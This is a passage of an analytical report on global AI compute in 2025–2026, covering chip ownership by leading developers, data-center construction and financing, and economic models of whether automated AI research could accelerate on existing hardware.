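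Agents make this worse because their requests include a long history of files, commands and results. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second if every request had 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, the same chips could generate only 500 million per second, 40 times fewer, even though their H100e count is the same.

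Newer chips have gained more in this kind of work than in raw calculation, which explains the gap between 4.6 and 2.6. But the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year for both short and long requests, no faster than its figure for computing power at the time. The November estimate uses a new index that also accounts for the links between chips. No single index is right for every use. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for agents, points out that the balance of calculation and memory varies widely with the model and the task.

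Software can also increase the output of the same rack. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, which raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Most large providers probably do this already, so they could not suddenly increase their output by adopting it.

Automated AI research would need both memory-heavy chips to run the AI researchers and raw computing power for their experiments. The growth in H100 equivalents (H100e) since 2025 understates how much capacity has become available for running the researchers, but it is about right for experiments.

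### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, or 5 million H100 equivalents (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or those they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page instead uses customs records to count chips by the country where they ended up, regardless of owner. It places about 10% of the compute made since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States.

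Ownership is a poor guide to who could start an acceleration, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute each of the five best-supplied developers had for its own research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute (million H100e) | 90% range |
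|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.7 |

The figure for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 GW of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 0.1, 0.4 and 1.7 million H100e, a 17-fold increase in two years. As a check, it also made an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025, and got 1.6 million.

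The Anthropic figure rests largely on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW. OpenAI had an interest in making Anthropic look small. But the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon built for Anthropic, already held 470,000 H100e at the time, and Anthropic rented many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above a million H100e is believable. The chips used by the laboratories inside Google and Meta are hard to separate from those used to select advertisements or serve cloud customers.

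The five estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the running stock if installation takes one quarter, and about half if it takes two. Epoch AI thinks the five probably had less than half. The other chips run video recommendation systems, image generators, and openly available models. Smaller AI companies and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics also use them.

The two leading laboratories' share has probably risen since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, and its annual spending is growing about fourfold, compared with threefold for OpenAI. In May, Epoch AI expected the compute of both to grow about fourfold over the year. At that rate, OpenAI would end 2026 with around 7 million H100e and Anthropic with nearly 5 million. Together they would have about 30%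 of the world's running compute (with a lag of one quarter), up from 18% a year earlier. Nobody has yet published a count to check these projections against.

The world total matters mainly as a limit on what one company could rent or buy from others without waiting for new chips.

### The shortage of 2026

One objection to calling all this hardware front-loaded is that none of it is held in reserve for an acceleration. Companies built it for customers, who in 2026 wanted more than was available. If a laboratory suddenly needed a few million more H100e, others would already be using them. On this view, compute is still scarce, and the scarcity would hold back an acceleration much as missing hardware would.

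Chips were scarce for most of the year. Hourly rental prices rose about 30% from January to May, and Epoch AI considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chip models by 17% to 21% from October 1. Even aging chips became more expensive at times. The hourly price of renting an H100 fell from about $3 in 2023 to little more than $2 during 2024, as expected for a chip that newer models are replacing. But rental prices for both the H100 and its successor, the H200, rose in the last week of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). One week is weak evidence of a trend, and the newer B300 became cheaper in the same week.

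Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply. The number of tokens processed by Google's services has grown about tenfold a year, and one estimate for all providers shows the same growth, while Epoch AI estimated that supply grew 3.4-fold a year. The comparison is rough because the tokens come from models of very different sizes. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025, the newest Nvidia chips alone could still have processed all the world's tokens with a large model, as long as the requests were short. Long requests from agents were likely to run into a limit.

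The situation was less clear by the end of November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in the preceding weeks. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who said some AI startups had signed up for more servers than they could use.

EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports an explanation Elon Musk gave in early December. He said prices were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips without fast connections, while large clusters with fast connections were becoming more expensive. The investor Gavin Baker said companies seeking at least 1,024 chips could not find enough even if they paid more than November's prices. Musk's company rents out large clusters and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia, so both profit when people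 believe in a shortage. If they are right, the spare chips are unsuitable for training a large model. They could still run AI researchers, since one copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips.

### What a busy chip can still do

The best reply to the objection is that a company can immediately switch chips from serving customers to research, without waiting for new ones to be built, although the shortage makes switching expensive.

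Large amounts of compute already in use have moved from one company to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year from xAI, a direct competitor that had built the site to train its own models. Colossus 1 alone added a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, with no new construction.

How much a company can increase its research and training compute without new chips depends on how it divides its existing ones. Epoch AI found that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and training on one side and inference on the other. If OpenAI had stopped serving customers, it could therefore only have doubled its compute for research and training. Its total compute was growing fourfold a year, so new chips would have produced the same doubling in six months. Turning away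 half its customers would have added 50%, equal to between three and four months of growth. Anthropic had less to gain, since most of its spending on compute in 2025 already went to research and training.

Google could redirect more computing power. It had about 4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, of which DeepMind used an estimated 1.6 million, so giving DeepMind all of it would have multiplied DeepMind's compute by 2.5. But Google says just over half of its AI computing capacity in 2026 is for its cloud business, and outside companies have paid for much of that capacity.

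Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is under long-term agreements, so a laboratory that wants more than its own share may have to buy out the current user. A laboratory has more freedom with the chips it already rents. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips for several years at a time, and during those years it can generally choose whether to use them to serve customers or run experiments. However, Epoch AI warns that a developer may be unable to move to research the compute that cloud companies use to run its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's Claude on their own platforms, and the compute used for this made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total in 2025.

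Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. At that level, a company that turned away half its business would lose almost $2 billion a month. Some of the customers would switch to competitors permanently, and the company would lose revenue it needs to persuade investors to pay for the next data center. No laboratory would do this for a modest gain in research speed.

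A company that believed it was months away from an acceleration might still give up revenue to get more research compute. By Epoch AI's figures, a new gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, and the sites in the previous section, apart from Colossus 2, took two years or more from first clearing the land. Giving up half its revenue for six months, around $11 billion, would be quick and fairly cheap by comparison. The company could turn away its least profitable customers first, or raise prices until enough of them left.

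## Counting what is committed but not yet built

A company that needs more compute than it can take from its customers may not have to order more, because a great deal is already on the way. The amount on the way is harder to estimate than the amount running, because a planned data center may exist only as a contract or a press release. Spending is the best place to start, since large companies have to report it every quarter.

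### Spending from 2024 to 2027

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Published totals for the AI buildout differ mostly because they cover different companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) also includes Oracle. The market researcher TrendForce, whose forecast appears in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, counts those five companies plus China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

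| Companies (billions of dollars) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | 250 | – | 720 to 740 | about 1,000 |
| The same four and Oracle | – | over 400 | over 800 | – |
| The same five and four Chinese companies | – | 465 | 957 | over 1,500 |

The 2024 figure and the 2025 figure for nine companies are calculated from growth rates in the same sources. Spending is roughly doubling in 2026, and the forecasts for 2027 imply further growth of about 40 to 60%. The trillion-dollar figure for 2027 is the least certain in the table, because Fitzgerald infers it from remarks to investors, such as Amazon's statement that it expects to spend "meaningfully more" next year.

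These forecasts have mostly risen. In January, the four companies' plans for 2026 added up to about $640 billion. TrendForce has raised its forecast for growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model in which AI-related capex rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. TrendForce expects nine companies to spend nearly that much in 2027, although its total also includes spending unrelated to AI.

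In October, Microsoft lowered its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity it had ordered. A cut for that reason reflects construction delays more than a decision to build less.

### What a gigawatt costs

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200 MW campus costs $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. About $5.6 billion of the $8.2 billion goes to chips and other computing equipment, $2.2 billion to the data center itself, and $0.4 billion to extra power infrastructure. Epoch AI put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt in 2025, with $30 billion for computing equipment and $14 billion for everything else, including land and construction labor.

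The two estimates are further apart than they look, because Van Nieuwerburgh's is per gigawatt of facility power and Epoch AI's is per gigawatt of IT power. By Van Nieuwerburgh's ratio, a campus with 1 GW of facility power has about 0.83 GW for its servers, so the $41 billion becomes $49 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Converted to facility power, Epoch AI's figure is roughly $30 billion per gigawatt. In Epoch AI's more recent records of individual sites, the cost is about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

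At $41 billion per gigawatt of facility power, the nine companies' spending would buy 23 GW in 2026 and 37 GW in 2027. At $30 billion, it would buy 32 GW and 50 GW. These conversions are rough, partly because some of the money is not spent on data centers. Of the $79 billion that Amazon invested in the third quarter of 2026, $51 billion was for its cloud business. But the totals omit what developers and their lenders spend on many of the data centers that these companies lease. Companies also pay for a site long before it opens, so part of the 2027 money is for capacity that will start in 2028 or later.

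Compute will grow faster than power capacity. The Blackwell chips at Stargate Abilene provide about 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects 2.2 million per gigawatt for an expansion next door that will use Nvidia's upcoming Rubin chips.

### Five degrees of firmness

Companies have announced much more data-center capacity than they are building. In a draft from March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh cited estimates that the United States had about 50 GW of data centers of all kinds and another 36 GW under construction, while announced and planned projects could add as much as 200 GW by 2032. The September version's estimate is 183 GW by 2032 and a further 118 GW after that. Such totals can include projects at any stage, from those that have only been announced to those that are nearly finished.

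| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A company has described a plan and perhaps a site | Nobody has to build it |
| Permitted | A government allows the buildings or their power plant | Nobody may want to pay for it |
| Contracted | A tenant, supplier or lender has signed | The contract may have an exit, and dates may slip |
| Under construction | Crews are at work | Power or chips may arrive late, or the tenant may leave |
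| Powered | Chips are running | Only the user is likely to change |

The committed pipeline consists of the third and fourth stages. Stargate, the $500 billion program of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, has had sites at every stage. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites with more than 9 GW of planned facility power. Once built, they could run about 20 million H100e, as much computing power as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Only Abilene had chips running. Five of the others were due to be complete at the end of 2028, and the seventh, in Ohio, had no completion date.

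A project can go through the stages out of order. At the Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage began construction in the third quarter of 2025. The campus will run on its own gas engines, and the first permit for them covered 709 MW, less than half of what it needs. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the company supplying the power got a new permit on November 19, 2026, for 620 engines totaling 2,582 MW. Until then, a count of permitted capacity would have left out most of a campus that had been under construction for about a year.

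Contracts can mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating near-term capacity. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a 20-year lease that OpenAI signed in August for a former uranium plant in Ohio. The site is to get at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure, more than the seven earlier locations combined. But construction will run through 2032, and only 800 MW of computing capacity is due in 2028. An estimate of what OpenAI could use in 2028 should therefore include less than 1 GW from this site.

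### Abilene from bare land to running chips

The Abilene campus began as a plan for a cryptocurrency mine, and its developers enlarged it after ChatGPT came out. President Trump officially announced the project in January 2025, about eight months after crews began clearing the land.

It has been harder to tell when the chips in a finished building start running. The third and fourth of the eight buildings looked complete in a satellite image from March 24, 2026, and Epoch AI's April report counted four buildings as operational. A few days later Oracle, which owns the chips, said that 200 MW was running, enough for two buildings. Epoch AI has since changed its start date for the third and fourth buildings to late May. In September Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings to OpenAI. Epoch AI's date for the last two, around the beginning of November, is an estimate based on how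 long the earlier ones took.

The newsletter Where's Your Ed At was much more skeptical in May. It argued that companies had finished very little of what they had announced, and that press reports called whole campuses operational when one phase had opened. It correctly counted two working buildings at Abilene. It also said that nobody had yet built a 1 GW site, although Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle passed 1 GW of facility power in March. It focused on Microsoft, which said it had added about a gigawatt in each of two successive quarters. The newsletter could trace only about 342 MW to the company's two best-known AI sites. But that is weak evidence that the rest does not exist, since even Epoch AI's systematic search has located less than half of the world's AI compute.

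A tenant may also have dropped out of a planned expansion at Abilene. From mid-2025 OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Crusoe discussed enlarging the campus from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW. The talks failed over financing terms and OpenAI's changing forecasts of how much capacity it needed, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*. OpenAI said it had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere. Oracle called the reports false, but Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion* points out that Oracle's rebuttal did not address whether the companies had dropped the lease.

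Crews had started clearing land for the expansion in November 2025, before OpenAI withdrew in March. Nvidia and Meta were reportedly interested in the site, but O'Brien (2026) reported in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* that Microsoft took it before the end of the month, with two buildings and a 900 MW power plant. Epoch AI expects both buildings to be running by November 2027 with about 1.5 million H100e, more than the eight original buildings have. The world will have about as much compute as it would have had otherwise, though headlines called this a cancellation. But a different company will control that compute, which matters a good deal if an acceleration happens inside one company.

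### Opposition at Lordstown

Epoch AI's April report mentioned a ban on future data centers in Lordstown, Ohio, where Stargate has its smallest site. The site is mainly a factory for AI servers, run by SoftBank and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, with a data center of at most 0.3 GW. The village council took up the ban in October 2025 after residents complained about noise and the environment. The local Tribune Chronicle (2025) reported a village official's explanation that the ban would apply only to future projects and that Foxconn's data center already had approval.

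Another developer wanted to build a $3.6 billion campus just south of the Stargate site and sued the village of Lordstown for the right to go ahead, according to *Lordstown hires legal counsel for lawsuit by data center developers* (The Vindicator, 2025). In December the village's lawyer recommended repealing the ban because Ohio courts look more favorably on temporary moratoriums (Tribune Chronicle). *Lordstown council approves moratorium on data centers* (Coupland, 2026) reports that the council then voted unanimously to issue no new permits for 180 days.

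Opposition extended beyond Lordstown. The radio station WYSU (2026) reported that about 18 Ohio municipalities had passed or were considering moratoriums on data centers by February 2026. Six months later, OpenAI signed its lease for the 10 GW campus in the state. Local opposition has so far kept some developers out of some towns, but it has not stopped a site that already had its approval.

### How much will open in 2027?

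SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, expects the world to add about 50 GW of data centers in 2027, about as much as existed at the end of 2024. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter thinks only about 25 GW will get built. He was responding to an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast of 43 GW, so the gap between the two estimates has since widened.

*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) supports its forecast with pictures of 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction. These campuses are due to deliver more than 24 GW during 2027, and most are more than halfway done, with outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place. SemiAnalysis also tracks several hundred other sites at that stage. Construction starts by the big American cloud companies and the pace of lease signings are both at record highs, which also supports the forecast.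 The article concedes that workers fail to show up and suppliers deliver late, but says its forecast already allows for this.

Gerstner offered no data and called the figure a "hunch", but there is a reasonable case for it. By SynMax's count, only about a third of the capacity once planned for 2026 is likely to open that year. A site with cooling units on its roof is not necessarily about to start operating. Abilene's third and fourth buildings needed about two more months after they looked finished, and Meta's tents in Ohio were complete but had no power. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in a dramatic forecast.

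Even so, 25 GW looks too low. If a quarter of the capacity at the 40 campuses slips into 2028, the rest still comes to 18 GW, and several hundred other sites would need to supply only 7 GW more to reach 25. A total of 50 GW would require many things to go well at sites that SemiAnalysis has not shown publicly. A total between 30 and 45 GW seems more likely than either figure.

The disagreement matters less for compute than a factor of two suggests, because buildings also need chips. If both forecasts refer to IT power and all of it goes to AI, then at 1.2 to 2.2 million H100e per gigawatt, Gerstner's 25 GW has room for about 30 to 55 million H100e, and SemiAnalysis' 50 GW for 60 to 110 million. If chip sales keep growing at the recent rate, about 58 million H100e will be ready to start running in 2027, allowing three months for installation. That is more than the new buildings could hold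 under Gerstner's forecast and less than they could hold under SemiAnalysis'. Either way, the year adds between 30 and 58 million H100e to an installed stock of about 39 million, which makes it 1.8 to 2.5 times as large.

### What holds companies to their plans

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Leases that a tenant cannot cancel have the same effect. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count slightly under $1 trillion of binding data center leases signed between January and mid-October 2026. (The article's subheading has $1.3 trillion, perhaps because it includes looser agreements.)

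Individual companies have disclosed sums of the same order. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Adding these totals would be a mistake because Anthropic rents chips from Google, so the same future data center may appear in Google's total as a purchase and in Anthropic's as rent.

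Borrowing also commits lenders and guarantors to the buildout. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans behind part of Anthropic's expansion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Investors pay in about 16 installments as the racks are delivered, and Anthropic's lease payments repay them. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees most of the debt. The interest rate is 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion and 8.5% on the unguaranteed portion, which is also repaid last. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centers at five sites, where Google covers part of the losses if the rent stops.

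If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Either way, somebody would still have the chips and want to earn money from them. A default could ruin investors while leaving the world's installed stock of chips about as large as before.

Other deals protect lenders in much the same way. Meta can end its lease at the Hyperion campus in Louisiana every four years starting in 2033, but if the property then sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference. Nvidia has reportedly promised SoftBank's subsidiary up to $105 billion on similar terms for OpenAI's Ohio campus.

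Some large contracts are easier to end. Anthropic's agreement to rent Colossus capacity from SpaceX is worth nearly $45 billion through May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Most of that hardware is already running, so ending the deal would change who uses it.

### What could still stop the building

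Money is the most obvious candidate. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the five American companies' capex will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. Free cash flow, the cash a company has left after investment, fell by 70% in a year at Fitzgerald's four companies, and it was negative in the third quarter for Amazon, Google and Meta. Oracle reportedly has more than $100 billion of debt for its Stargate commitments. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost almost 13% of its market value, or about $500 billion, in one day in late October after its results were weaker than analysts expected.

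Epoch AI nevertheless concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its best evidence is that investors arranged much of Anthropic's $50 billion in early 2026, before the company's revenue rose sharply. Broadcom and two investment firms want to finance more than 20 GW for AI laboratories by 2028 in the same way. The argument holds for the next year or so, but it is weaker for a general downturn, because the companies that guarantee the loans also depend on the AI boom. For example, Google guarantees rent at data centers built for Anthropic while Google's own free cash flow is negative.

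Whether lenders stay confident depends on revenue. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, judged the risks to the wider economy moderate but warned that the boom can last only if AI companies meet high expectations for their earnings. Wang and Chen find that in some parts of the industry capex has grown faster than revenue. Some signs of strain appeared in the autumn, when Anthropic's growth slowed and Amazon's and Google's results fell short of forecasts. Demand for computing still looked strong. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's chief financial officer said that demand exceeded supply.

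Governments can also refuse permits. Texas issued none for data center gas plants for two months in the fall of 2026, then approved about 5 GW within a week in November. Thomas expects another 4 to 8 GW before January 19, when a new governor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office. Hinojosa promised during her campaign to pause all data center permits, but has said a governor cannot stop projects that already have them. The possibility of a pause may give developers a reason to hurry. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* assumes the Texas moratorium will have little effect on the nearly $90 billion of data centers under construction in the state.

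After candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won in November, OpenAI discussed revising its expectations for 2027 capacity, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI promises to listen to communities on data centres after election result* that the company also promised to listen to the communities where it builds. Thomas estimated after the election that new governors could pause 41% of the country's planned data centers.

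All three threats mainly affect capacity that nobody has started to build. A lender who has paid for half a data center usually does better by finishing it, and most moratoriums apply to new permits. So most of the capacity due in 2027 will probably open, though some of it late. The plans for 2029 and later could still shrink a great deal.

### Why companies build before the need is certain

The companies themselves mostly attribute the buildout to customer demand. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and because a large site takes about two years to build, it has to start now to have new capacity to sell then. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that spreading the investment over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the opportunity does not allow it.

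Rivalry is part of the reason companies invest enormous sums while returns are still very uncertain. Van Nieuwerburgh points to research on how competition for future profits can lead them to do this. A company that waits until it is sure may lose the site, the turbines and the memory chips to a competitor. Microsoft's quick move on the land that OpenAI gave up at Abilene fits this account. Suppliers add to the pressure, since Nvidia and Broadcom sell more chips when they lend their credit to customers who could not otherwise afford them.

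There is little public evidence on whether any companies are building because they expect AI to take over AI research. Fitzgerald counts mentions of "superintelligence" in the companies' calls with investors, and in October the count was zero for both Amazon and Google. This is a poor test because executives on those calls want to convince shareholders that the money will come back soon, and because Amazon and Google build largely for tenants such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have more use for research compute. A laboratory that expected to automate its research by 2028 would sign the same leases as one that expected only more customers, and could truthfully justify them to lenders by pointing to expected customers.

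Capacity built for customers can also become available for other work if the software becomes more efficient. Meta told investors that its Muse models are very expensive to run and that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If it succeeds and use of Muse grows less than tenfold, Meta will no longer need some of the chips it is now buying to serve its users.

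## Estimating how much computing power an acceleration would need

No laboratory has yet had AI do all of its research, so researchers have to estimate how much compute an acceleration would need by modeling how research effort turns into progress. Their estimates range from less compute than a single leading laboratory already has to more than the world's existing chip factories could supply.

Running the AI researchers probably takes a modest amount of compute. Most of the disagreement is about the experiments they would need.

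### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

The lowest requirement follows from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If AI became able to do every task in AI research and nobody installed another chip after that, better software would still let the existing chips run more AI researchers or more capable ones. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress would speed up only if the AI workforce grew faster than the work got harder.

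Forethought illustrates this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing even though the number of AIs keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings take even less time.

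Chan and colleagues express the same idea in an equation, which can be rearranged as:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at once, and β (beta) sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. Once AI does all the research on fixed chips, software that is twice as good supports twice as much research labor, so E rises in step with A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises over time only if λ is larger than β. The condition for an acceleration is therefore:

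r = λ ÷ β > 1

The ratio r, called the *returns to research effort*, is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, progress slows over time.

Past data give some idea of r. For image recognition, Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for less relevant fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Forethought raised its estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures miss some kinds of software progress. It then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had made that progress while their compute was growing fast. Both adjustments are largely guesswork, and the final range allows either outcome.

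Chan and colleagues use newer estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of them the 90% range extends below 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. Forethought's report and the paper by Chan and colleagues are also not independent, since Tom Davidson co-wrote both.

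### How fast it could go

Chan and colleagues average the estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about the current pace, nine doublings take 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that twice as many researchers achieve 2.6 times as much, although the paper lists duplicated effort as a reason to expect less than double. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. But it could also take less time, because the calculation starts from today's pace, and millions of AI researchers would presumably speed up progress from the first day. Forethought guesses that software would double every month or two soon after full automation.

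If the first doubling takes one month and r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but AI software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. That may be comparable to the yearly improvement from software and hardware together when Forethought made the estimate. So even an acceleration that fades could bring a year of rapid progress without any new chips.

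Training could slow an acceleration, because a new model takes months to train and adding researchers does not remove the wait. Forethought answers that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the company could finish in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. It could also improve an existing model with better tools or short rounds of extra training.

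### Waiting for the same machines

Skeptics accept that AI could supply a huge amount of research labor, but they doubt that this would speed up research very much, because researchers usually have to run experiments on chips to know whether an idea works. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, each researcher would have a thousandth of the computing power. As the easy ideas run out, each further improvement would take more experiments, so progress on fixed hardware would slow.

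Economists describe this kind of problem with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on the pace of research, however much labor the laboratory adds. A standard formula is:

pace of research = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

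L is research labor and C is research compute, with today's level of each set to 1. The table shows how many times faster research goes when L grows and C stays at 1.

| Research labor multiplied by | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 270 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Ceiling | 5.7 | 32 | none | none |

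The columns hardly differ with ten times the labor, but with a million times the labor they range from a modest speed-up to an enormous one. Epoch AI has made the skeptical case using an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing, which is the table's first column. Davidson (2025) writes in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that other economic estimates imply ceilings between about 2 and 100.

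*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ for AI research using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes labor and compute good substitutes.

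But the largest training runs were growing at the same time. If useful experiments have to be close to that size, each one became more expensive relative to wages. Under that assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments. Research on a fixed stock of chips could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu think is implausible.

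The data are too limited to show which of these results is right. There are only 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu had only one reported figure for how companies divide their compute, which was that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and every year, so the number of near-frontier experiments in their second model is constant by assumption. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

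### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Davidson argues that figures from manufacturing are of little use for understanding AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to equipment varied by about a factor of two, while an acceleration would change it by several factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would speed up sixfold if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

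A second reply is that research needs experiments, and experiments need less compute as software improves. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The gain doesn't help if useful experiments must stay close to the size of the largest models, because a company will use the same gain to make those models better. But Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

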